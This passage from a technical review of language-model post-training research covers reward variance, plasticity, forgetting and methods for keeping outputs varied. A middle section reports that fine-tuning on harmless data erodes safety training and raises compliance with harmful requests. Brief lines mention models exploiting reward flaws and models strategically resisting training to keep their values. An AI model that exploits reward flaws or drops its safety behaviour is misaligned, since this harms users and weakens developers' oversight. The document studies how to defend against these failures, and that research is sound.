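where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to changes in its weights. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, this ceiling falls by a factor of 100, however poor the average reward is. PPO has a similar ceiling. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as one over the variance of the reward, while the time for SFT grows only with the logarithm of one over the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which gives the pattern in the table.

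They tested this on seven text-generation tasks with GPT-2 and T5, two early language models. Three of the tasks had many prompts on which all the model's answers earned similarly low rewards. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average test reward of 0.12, while a round of SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. Raising the learning rate, the temperature or the entropy bonus did not really help.

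Poor sampling could also explain these failures, so Razin and colleagues trained small classifiers for which they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on examples where the model had learned to give the correct label a low probability, while SFT worked quickly on the same examples.

These results support the mechanism but provide little evidence about RLHF. The models had little spread in reward because the tasks were unlike their pretraining text, not because preference training had narrowed them. Razin and colleagues thought that nearly deterministic outputs were unlikely to be a problem in language models, and they used no rewards learned from human feedback. Models that nearly always answer 7 or oak are closer to that extreme case. On one dataset, SFT on 1% of the prompts, with 40% of the usual number of updates, let later reinforcement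 learning reach 96% of the reward that followed a full round of SFT. A developer who wants to teach a narrowed model a new behaviour may therefore need to show it only a few examples first.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to RLHF in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives all the language model's answers similar scores. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores out can do better. They also showed that a reward model can work well for one language model and provide almost no signal for another. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights supported the theory. A second round of RLHF on a narrowed model could be slow for the same reason, since a reward model will probably give similar scores to near-identical answers.

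### Learning from supplied answers

SFT doesn't have this problem. Examples that conflict with a narrow model's usual outputs produce larger gradients. The gradient on a token's logit is about twice as large when the model gives that token a 1% probability as when it gives it 50%.

This makes SFT on unfamiliar answers more likely to disrupt a narrow model than to leave it unchanged. A long example can contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and learning them changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The Adam optimiser, which most developers use, rescales its updates, so tripling the gradient doesn't triple the step. But the unlikely tokens still have the most influence on the step's direction. This fits the finding in *Shadow-FT* that an instruct model began with a much larger gradient than its base model and often ended up with lower scores.

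If an instruct model improves slowly under reinforcement learning, a plausible cause is that its rewards vary too little. If it gets worse after SFT, the p(1 − p) argument doesn't apply, and the updates may have been too large or the examples too poor.

### Thirty-two passes over the same examples

The most direct evidence that a narrow model gains less from reinforcement learning comes from Liu and colleagues. They trained EvoLM-4B, a base model with 4 billion weights, on 100,000 maths examples and saved checkpoints after 2 and 32 passes over the data. Both checkpoints come from training on the same examples in the same order, so they differ only in the number of passes.

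Between 2 and 32 passes, the model's entropy per token fell from 0.184 to 0.024, equivalent to a drop from about 1.20 to 1.02 plausible next tokens at each step. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the gain from making several attempts instead of one fell from 15.3 to 11.2 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues then gave each model the same reinforcement learning, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. The table shows average scores on five maths benchmarks and three general ones.

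| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes with a modified loss | 8.5 | 15.2 | 6.7 |
| 32 passes of SFT, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The model with 32 passes started less than a point ahead of the model with 2 passes and finished two points behind, so a lack of room to improve can't explain its smaller gain. The modified loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model finds unlikely, recovered only a little of the difference.

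*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives figures for the earlier point that pass@k with many attempts is a better guide than accuracy when choosing a checkpoint. Among models trained on a single dataset with different SFT settings, pass@k and the loss on held-out examples each predicted how the models would rank after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of at least 0.90.

The model with 32 passes had much larger gradients throughout reinforcement learning, yet its weights changed less. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the vanishing-gradient argument, which predicts smaller gradients for the narrower model. Liu and colleagues think that excessive SFT had moved the model into a sharp region, where small changes in the weights cause large changes in the output. The theorem from Razin and colleagues is consistent with these large gradients, because a large γ can offset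 a small spread in rewards. Gradients from different batches may also have cancelled each other out, which would explain why the weights changed so little. The experiment doesn't test these explanations separately.

Liu and colleagues repaired the over-trained model in two steps. They first averaged its weights with those of the original base model, which halved every change that SFT had made. They then found the tokens in sample answers where the two models' entropy differed most. These were mostly logical connectives, the words that link one step of reasoning to the next. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much each neuron raised the token's score and reset the top 1% of neurons to their base-model values.

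Averaging raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0, and resetting neurons added another half point. The gain of 12.1 in the table exaggerates the benefit, because the repair had cut the starting score from 10.0 to 5.4. Comparing final scores is fairer, and the repaired model finished only half a point above the model that had stopped after 2 passes. It was slightly worse at maths (19.7 against 20.0) but better on the general benchmarks (15.3 against 14.1).

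The effect was smaller and less consistent in a second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to handle customer-service requests with software tools. After reinforcement learning, the moderately trained model averaged 53.8 and the over-trained one 52.5. The over-trained model was 8 points behind on retail requests, which matched its training, but almost 4 points ahead on airline requests. The researchers say their repair brought the over-trained model level with or above the moderately trained one on both tasks, but on retail requests the repaired model scored 77.0 and the moderately trained one 78.3. They don't report scores from before reinforcement learning, so the gains can't be compared. They used weight decay, which limits how large the weights grow, in this experiment but not the first. That might partly explain the smaller effect, though the model and the task also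 differed.

Excessive SFT caused the damage in these experiments. Neither included preference optimisation before reinforcement learning. In the first, Liu and colleagues left out weight decay and kept the learning rate constant so that over-training would have its full effect. Their setup was extreme but not absurd, since OpenAI made sixteen passes over its SFT data for InstructGPT.

RLHF could do similar damage if low entropy is the cause, because preference optimisation also lowers entropy. Damage from RLHF is less likely if the cause is how far the weights have moved, since reinforcement learning moved them much less than SFT had in the maths experiment. An experiment could separate the two explanations by raising the over-trained model's sampling temperature during reinforcement learning until its entropy matched that of the other model. If the over-trained model still learned less,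 low entropy would be an unlikely explanation.

### Models that trained for too long

Pretraining, like SFT, can make a model harder to adapt, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, to follow instructions, and tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on. But after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. It was roughly as good as a version pretrained on half as many tokens.

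To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and added random noise to those weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so more pretraining still gives a better result after the noise. Later, the improvement slows down and the added fragility outweighs it. A simplified linear model behaves the same way. Noise can damage each new feature it learns, and the last features improve the model too little to make up for that.

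Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it does more damage to a fragile model. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but can change the weights too little for the model to learn the new task. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the new task, long pretraining eventually hurt performance on that task for two of six datasets and raised the loss on ordinary web text for four.

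An instruct model shares its pretraining with its base model, so overtraining can't by itself explain why one would adapt worse than the other. Overtraining could make a model more vulnerable to damage from post-training, which might affect the next round of fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues did not test this, and they did not see the overtraining effect in 7-billion-weight models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

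Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the number of tokens is not the main cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Under simple gradient descent with a learning rate of η, training tends to settle where the sharpness of the loss is about 2/η, so halving the learning rate allows sharpness to double. A sharper model's loss rises more quickly when its weights change.

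Two of the models that Rofin and colleagues studied make this explanation more convincing. Their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply. In one of the two, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, but *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports their explanation with an intervention. Small models pretrained with higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decline learned new data with less forgetting, even when these settings made the base model worse.

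Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more prone both to learning new features and to forgetting old ones, so on this account these models aren't rigid. They also found that fine-tuning with a high learning rate causes more forgetting than with a low one, even when both models fit the new examples equally well. This matches the damage that Ruan and colleagues saw in instruct models after about eight updates, and it strengthens the suspicion that a badly chosen learning rate caused some of it. Rofin's checkpoints came from pretraining, so the results don't show that preference training makes a model sharper.

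Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found another pretraining setting that affects adaptability. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and many developers set its strength to 0.1. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different strengths of weight decay and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Strengths above 0.1 generally gave better results. On reasoning tasks, the best strength was 1.0 for models with a short pretraining run and 0.3 for a 1-billion-weight model trained seven times as long.

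In the longer run, the model with the default weight decay had the lowest loss after pretraining, at 2.609, against 2.621 for a weight decay of 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. The models trained with those two higher values did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer who selects a base model by pretraining loss alone may therefore pick one that adapts less well.

It isn't clear why weight decay helps. In models trained with more of it, a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's sentiment or topic from the model's internal activations. These models also fitted their training text less closely. Han and colleagues offer both as possible explanations, since either could make a model easier to adapt. The study tested only base models, but it is still relevant when comparing instruct models from different companies, because differences in adaptability may come from undisclosed pretraining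 settings.

Larger models appear to keep their plasticity for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding the embedding table) on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese.

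At first, practice on other languages generally helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. Eventually, every model began to learn it more slowly, the smallest after the first cycle and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the number of training tokens before this slowdown grows with the number of weights to the power 0.83, so a model ten times as large can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it slows. This predicts that the slowdown would begin at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

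Those predictions roughly match what Springer and colleagues observed at both sizes. By the same formula, a model with 8 billion weights would begin to lose plasticity at about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. But this estimate applies the formula to a model about 25 times larger than any in the experiment, and it ignores differences in data and learning rate. The measured changes were also small. For example, the 314-million-weight model's learning speed improved by little more than 1.5% before it started to decline.

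Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages at once, so switching between languages was not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for an internal cause and found that some models had larger weights, more neurons that were nearly inactive, or attention heads that attended to either almost everything or almost nothing. None of these tracked the loss of plasticity in every model. If the loss depends on the length of training, RLHF should add little to it, because post-training normally uses far fewer tokens than pretraining.

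### When reward training speeds up later learning

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general link between reward training and slow learning. Its design comes from a 1967 experiment on learned helplessness. Pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could stop them by pressing a panel. Most of the dogs without control later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided.

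Schulz replaced the dogs with two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B and the shocks with rewards in a game where the model chooses A or B twice. The first copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A, and seldom for any other sequence. The second copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different letters and several possible target sequences.

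The copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs, with an average advantage of 4.02 percentage points of expected reward (95% interval: 2.76 to 5.16), but both groups reached about the same score after 16 updates. The advantage also appeared in eight other starting checkpoints, where it averaged 3.02 points, and in four checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-weight model, where it averaged 3.90 points.

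The copies that learned faster were also narrower during the first game. The copies with control chose B and then A in 98.6% of rounds, while their partners' most common sequence made up 58%. On two of the new targets, the copies with control started with a lower probability of the right answer than their partners but overtook them within four updates. By the p(1 − p) argument, they should have learned more slowly if everything else about the two copies had been equal.

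The first round of training had also changed how each copy responds to an update. Schulz built a linear approximation of each copy from its weights, and these approximations closely predicted the early learning curves. When he kept each copy's starting answers but gave both copies the same response to updates, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. A model's current answers therefore only partly predict how fast it will learn, which also limits how well entropy or accuracy can predict plasticity.

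Useful rewards helped, and arbitrary rewards did little or no harm, although the original helplessness theory would suggest that they had harmed the second copy. Schulz tested this by training reference copies that received no rewards in the first game. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. The copies without control gained 0.56 points more, a difference that could be due to chance.

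Much of the benefit came from practice. Copies that learned from the same answers through SFT, without the rewards, gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore gave both copies in each pair the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards. For one copy the rewards always followed the same sequence, and for the other they fell on random rounds. He then used SFT to teach both copies a longer game with three choices at each turn. The copies with consistent rewards gained 8.67 points more and had an advantage in all 16 pairs.

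These experiments show that reward training which narrows a model's answers can also make it a faster learner, but they don't show that RLHF does so in practice. The games were tiny, only the feed-forward parts of the last four layers could change, and the first round of training reinforced a rule that the model already knew. The training used no human feedback or learned reward model. The test is also weak evidence about undoing a trained habit. In the replication, the advantage on the reversed sequence was only 0.61 points and could have been due to chance, although all the copies had kept practising that sequence in another game and so had less to learn.

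Schulz suggests that noisy rewards could slow later learning by weakening the link between a model's answers and its rewards. This explanation would apply to an AI judge that gives the same answer different scores on different readings. It applies less clearly to an ordinary RLHF reward model, which gives the same text the same score every time, even if the people whose judgements it learned from disagreed. To test the idea, he proposes that a developer could shuffle the rewards for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run and see whether the model then takes longer to learn something new.

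## How can a model be hard to adapt and still lose its alignment easily?

A small amount of fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions and answers. This raised the model's compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 2.1% to 12.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compliance rose from 3.2% to 9.8%.

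Losing alignment easily looks like the opposite of resistance to fine-tuning. If instruct models are hard to adapt, a few thousand harmless examples shouldn't change how they respond to requests that don't appear in those examples.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a single cause for both effects, which they call elasticity. On their account, a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, so alignment is hard to add and easy to lose. The paper won a best-paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

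Ji and colleagues treat training as data compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training loss therefore shortens the code. They treat a model trained on several datasets as a single code for all of them. The largest dataset has the most influence on that code, because shortening the code for common text saves the most bits.

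The theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset, an alignment dataset that is k times smaller, and a third dataset that is smaller still. As the third dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining dataset is a million times larger than the alignment dataset, compression of the alignment data changes about a million times as fast, up to the same factor.

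Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. The size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to the stretch:

force ∝ (size of dataset) × (change in KL divergence).

The spring analogy is limited because a stretched spring returns by itself when the force stops, while a model's weights don't change until someone trains it again.

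Elasticity leads to two predictions. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so moving it towards alignment is harder than moving it back. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model, the faster it returns when later training pushes the other way. (A model that reasons about its training and behaves strategically to preserve its values would also resist, but that is a different phenomenon.)

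### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on each of three datasets. They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and collected each one's answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when later checkpoints were trained on earlier ones' answers, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

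The results are impressively consistent, but the two directions train on different answers. Some text is easier to predict for any model, so a lower loss doesn't prove that the weights moved more easily. The checkpoints also came from a single short round of SFT, so the test can't show how hard it is to teach a model something unfamiliar.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training started the second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and finished lower. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to resistance near the pretrained distribution. A parallel experiment on safety showed the same pattern. The pattern also held for reviews when the second stage used DPO, or when the negative reviews came first.

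A faster drop in score would be weak evidence on its own, because a model that starts with a higher score has further to drop. More surprisingly, the models with more positive training ended with lower scores than those with less.

Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost their positive style faster at first and more slowly later. Longer pretraining had the same effect in TinyLlama, a small model tested at checkpoints between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens. The theorem predicts an effect of pretraining volume, but one would also be expected from Springer and colleagues' finding that long pretraining can make a model's weights more fragile.

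The effect of size may not hold for other kinds of fine-tuning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave models with 3 to 32 billion weights the same safety training and then fine-tuned them on school maths. Larger models kept more of their safety training at a given KL distance from where they started. The two results are compatible, because Ji and colleagues trained models in the opposite direction and compared them after a fixed number of examples. A larger model may learn more from each example, including examples that reverse its earlier training.

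### Sequential training is not joint compression

The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets jointly, so their order makes no difference. Real training is sequential, and Ji and colleagues do not test whether it is equivalent to joint compression.

Fine-tuned models differ in important respects from a joint code, which compresses all the training data together and gives each dataset influence in proportion to its size. Suppose a model learns from a billion documents, then 10,000 alignment examples, then 1,000 examples of something else. In a joint code, the alignment examples would make up one part in 100,000 and barely affect the model's answers, and the last 1,000 would matter even less. In practice, both sets can change the model's behaviour substantially, because fine-tuning updates come only from the new data. OpenAI had to mix pretraining text back into InstructGPT's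 RLHF training to limit forgetting, which would have been unnecessary if the original corpus had kept its full influence.

The theorem's direction is also a problem. Ji and colleagues define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so a higher rate means better compression, yet they interpret a rise as damage. Suppose the pretraining set is 100 times the size of the alignment set, and each answer is either half or one and a half times as common as average, independently in each dataset. Adding a little unrelated data then changes the fit to the alignment data about 100 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data, which matches the theorem. But the fit to the alignment data improves, because the new data dilutes pretraining patterns that don't match the alignment data. The case for rebound therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theorem.

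Dataset size can't be the whole explanation either. Bach and colleagues compared 3,000-example subsets of the same harmless dataset and found that some damaged safety much more than others. The most damaging examples left Qwen2.5 closer to its base model than to its original instruct version, as elasticity would suggest. But Llama 3.1 remained much closer to its instruct version, with a KL divergence of 0.14 from it and 0.51 from the base model. Safety can therefore deteriorate while most of the effects of post-training remain.

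Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived an alternative account from the updates themselves. Each step of SFT raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probability of what the model currently produces. They call the second part the rebound force. In the simplest case, where learning one token doesn't affect the others, it equals

−P(aligned) · Σ a² + P(unaligned) · Σ u²,

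where a and u are the shares of each token among the aligned and unaligned answers. A negative value pushes the model away from alignment.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If it always refuses with the same token, the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it spreads its refusals evenly over ten tokens, the force is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. Narrow outputs could therefore make alignment easier to lose, even though the formula has no term for pretraining data. (The full equation also multiplies the force by P(aligned) · P(unaligned), so change is slow when a model almost always behaves one way.)

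Huang and colleagues tested this with four versions of a safety dataset, ranging from a fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B learned less from the narrower versions and lost their safety training faster, even when the comparison started from the same level of safety. This also happened when the later data had nothing to do with safety. These results are consistent with the theory, but Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces directly. They also used only SFT on base models, so the experiment doesn't show that narrowing from RLHF has the same effect.

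Rebound also occurred in the other direction. Models first trained to misbehave lost most of that misbehaviour after a few updates on harmless answers.

### Returning to old behaviour and learning something new

An instruct model could easily return to something the base model could already do, yet struggle to learn something that neither version can do, which explains much of the apparent contradiction. Losing a habit of refusing requires little new knowledge, because the base model already had the alternative behaviour and post-training may only have made it less likely. Learning an unfamiliar language or method of proof requires abilities that may not be in the weights at all. Ji and colleagues' tests of resistance and rebound don't measure this kind of learning.

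Being hard to adapt and losing alignment easily can also be the same effect. Instruct models lost maths skills after direct fine-tuning, and they can lose their safety training in the same way. Such a model is hard to improve without damage, though it may be easy to change.

A model that appears to have returned to its old behaviour still keeps traces of the training in between. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers, then reversed the effect until its safety score was back to about where it began. In one run, the reversed model gave the tokens in those safe answers a typical probability of 35%, compared with 25% before any of this training. Models given more of the first round of training also relearned the safe behaviour faster. This can help developers restore lost safety behaviour, but the same happened with misbehaviour. A model that has been corrected and now passes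 its tests may still relapse more easily than one that never misbehaved.

### Why SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning

How much a model forgets depends heavily on how it learns the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on four instruct models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For SFT they used correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and for reinforcement learning they used GRPO with verifiable rewards. After training each model on one task, they measured the average drop in its scores on the others, including two safety tests. The table gives results for the two largest models in percentage points, and a negative drop means an improvement.

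| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
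| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction following better, but it hurt performance on other tasks far more. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain, even with more passes over the data. Llama had already been through post-training, yet it gained 60 points on arithmetic puzzles with no average loss on other tasks, which is also evidence against a general resistance to further training.

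This result is surprising if reverse KL makes reinforcement learning concentrate on one peak of a distribution and drop the others. Chen and colleagues used bell curves to explore why it happens. When the model was a single curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT, because the curve had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from the old curve to cover the new task.

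They attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model writes during training. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare each reward with an average, also forgot little, though they learned less. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting when all the answers were generated before training began. Generating new answers before each pass over the data prevented most of this forgetting and took less compute than full reinforcement learning.

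*RL's Razor* (2025) attributes forgetting to how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model, whereas SFT can end up far from it, depending on its examples. Lambert reports that this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across several kinds of training. In a small image-classification experiment, SFT on examples chosen to minimize the distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. But Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their runs.

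Style may explain why even correct examples do harm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, in a simple one-token classifier, fitting the style of new answers can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. Bach and colleagues found something similar in language models. The harmless examples that did the most damage were often questions with very short answers, unlike the long answers that instruct models usually give.

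The reinforcement learning in these comparisons used verifiable rewards or toy tasks. Another round of RLHF might not be as safe, because a learned reward model can give high scores to changes that damage other behaviour.

### Protecting alignment without freezing the model

Developers can prepare a model for later fine-tuning or choose the later data more carefully. Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), does the first. Instead of the current model's average reward, FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a set KL distance of that model, and it keeps the usual KL penalty. Solving for that worst case replaces the average reward with

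−λ · ln E[exp(−r/λ)],

where r is the reward and a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always earns 0.5, and another earns 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Their averages are equal, but with λ at 0.2 the first scores 0.5 and the second about 0.14. The second is riskier because a small shift in probability towards its bad answers would lower its reward. As λ grows very large, FRPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

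Sabbaghi and colleagues gave instruct models safety training with FRPO or GRPO, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or maths. The FRPO models kept more of their safety behaviour than the GRPO models did. They did not do so by learning less, since the Mistral model trained with FRPO rose from 48.7% to 56.2% on GSM8K, while the GRPO version rose from 48.4% to 55.5%.

They also tested maths skills by training one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and another with FRPO. Both reached 73.0% on a maths test and were then fine-tuned on 25,000 coding examples. Afterwards, the GRPO copy scored 42.3% in maths and the FRPO copy scored 64.5%, while both scored about 62% on the coding test. The 64.5% score used a λ of 2, the best of the seven values tested. Values between 0.1 and 10 gave maths scores of 44.5% to 64.5%, so a poor choice of λ would give much less protection.

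Bach and colleagues' method filters the later training data instead. In each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss and measures the size of each remaining example's gradient. It then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. When Qwen3 4B learned four tasks in turn, it complied with 16.6% of harmful requests after ordinary training, 11.8% after training on a random subset, and 6.0% after training with this method. Part of the benefit therefore came from training on less data.

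Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety better still, but lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points across three models. These examples barely conflict with what the model already does, so they are safe partly because they teach it little. In *Selective Generalization*, Clarke, Cocola and colleagues found a similar trade-off across seven methods for improving capabilities while preserving alignment. Mixing in alignment data was not enough to prevent misalignment, and a simple KL penalty on that data worked better than more sophisticated methods.

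The conflict is clearest when developers deliberately make a model hard to alter. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The model fitted harmless new data less well than ordinary models did, and it lost much of its general helpfulness after fine-tuning on maths.

FRPO mostly avoids this trade-off when the new task has little to do with safety. But training a model to be more helpful can conflict with refusing harmful requests, and when Sabbaghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning for this, the settings that best preserved safety gave slightly smaller gains in helpfulness. FRPO might also slow later reinforcement learning on the same reward, though they did not test this, because it favours models whose answers all earn similar scores, which gives later training little signal to learn from.

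## Which changes to training keep outputs varied?

A larger KL penalty is a crude way to preserve variety because it keeps the model close to its reference model, including that model's faults. Researchers have tried more selective methods, which change the training objective, how training chooses and rewards answers, or the data. Most of these methods make outputs more varied, and some also improve quality, but many of the tests measure almost the same thing that the training rewarded.

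### Separating variety from closeness

The KL penalty rewards entropy and closeness to the reference model, and a single weight, β, controls both. In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight and maximise

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the entropy of the model in training. H(π, π_ref) is the average of −ln π_ref(y) over that model's answers, so it is large when the model writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. Setting α equal to β gives back the usual KL penalty. The optimum is

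π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

In the earlier example, the answer that 60% of raters preferred got 98% of the probability when β was 0.1. Raising α to 0.2 lowers that to 88%, and raising it to 1 gives exactly 60%.

The same change weakens the reference model's influence, because α also divides the exponent on π_ref. If the reference model assigns a garbled answer a millionth of the probability of a good one, then with α at 1 and β at 0.1, the trained model assigns it about a quarter, unless the reward model also gives it a lower reward. The best α is therefore usually between β and 1. Reproducing the raters' split exactly would also copy their errors, which probably explain much of the 37% disagreement rate in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used.

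The method also has a DPO version, which needs no reward model:

loss = −log σ( α · log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β · log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

Its optimum is the ordinary DPO optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α, which is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of α/β. Unlike a per-token temperature, this preserves the ranking of whole answers by probability.

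Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct with β at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1, then drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of variety against three of quality. In all nine combinations, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature of a DPO model. In six of the nine, it also beat all the stronger methods, which raise the temperature but cut off unlikely tokens. More variety still meant lower quality, but the text never became mostly nonsense, unlike text sampled at high token temperatures.

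In maths, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10% on the hardest school problems when each model had 128 attempts. Soft Preference Learning needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result on those problems. It also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy, which fits the idea that the ordinary objective makes a model overconfident.

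### Other penalties and adjusted rewards

An older approach keeps a single weight but replaces reverse KL with a different measure of distance. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues tried several in 2023. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least variety, while forward KL gave the most variety but lower accuracy.

The reason is visible in the optimum for a forward KL penalty, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as

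π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. A lower reward now reduces an answer's probability by division instead of exponentially. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1, with β at 0.01. The worse one keeps 4.8% of the probability under forward KL and 0.005% under reverse KL. But bad answers survive for the same reason. If the reference model rambles 90% of the time and rambling costs one point of reward, the forward KL optimum still rambles in about 0.9% of its answers, while the reverse KL optimum practically never does. Forward KL also does nothing for a good answer that is merely rare, since two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model.

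In RLVR, researchers have also removed the penalty or gradually weakened it. *SAGE* (2026) describes a common pattern in which pass@k improves but training becomes less stable, so that the model exploits flaws in the reward or does worse on its first attempt.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead, so that the optimum gives every good answer the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses a threshold to separate good answers from the rest. In each batch, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z, and every good answer y then earns

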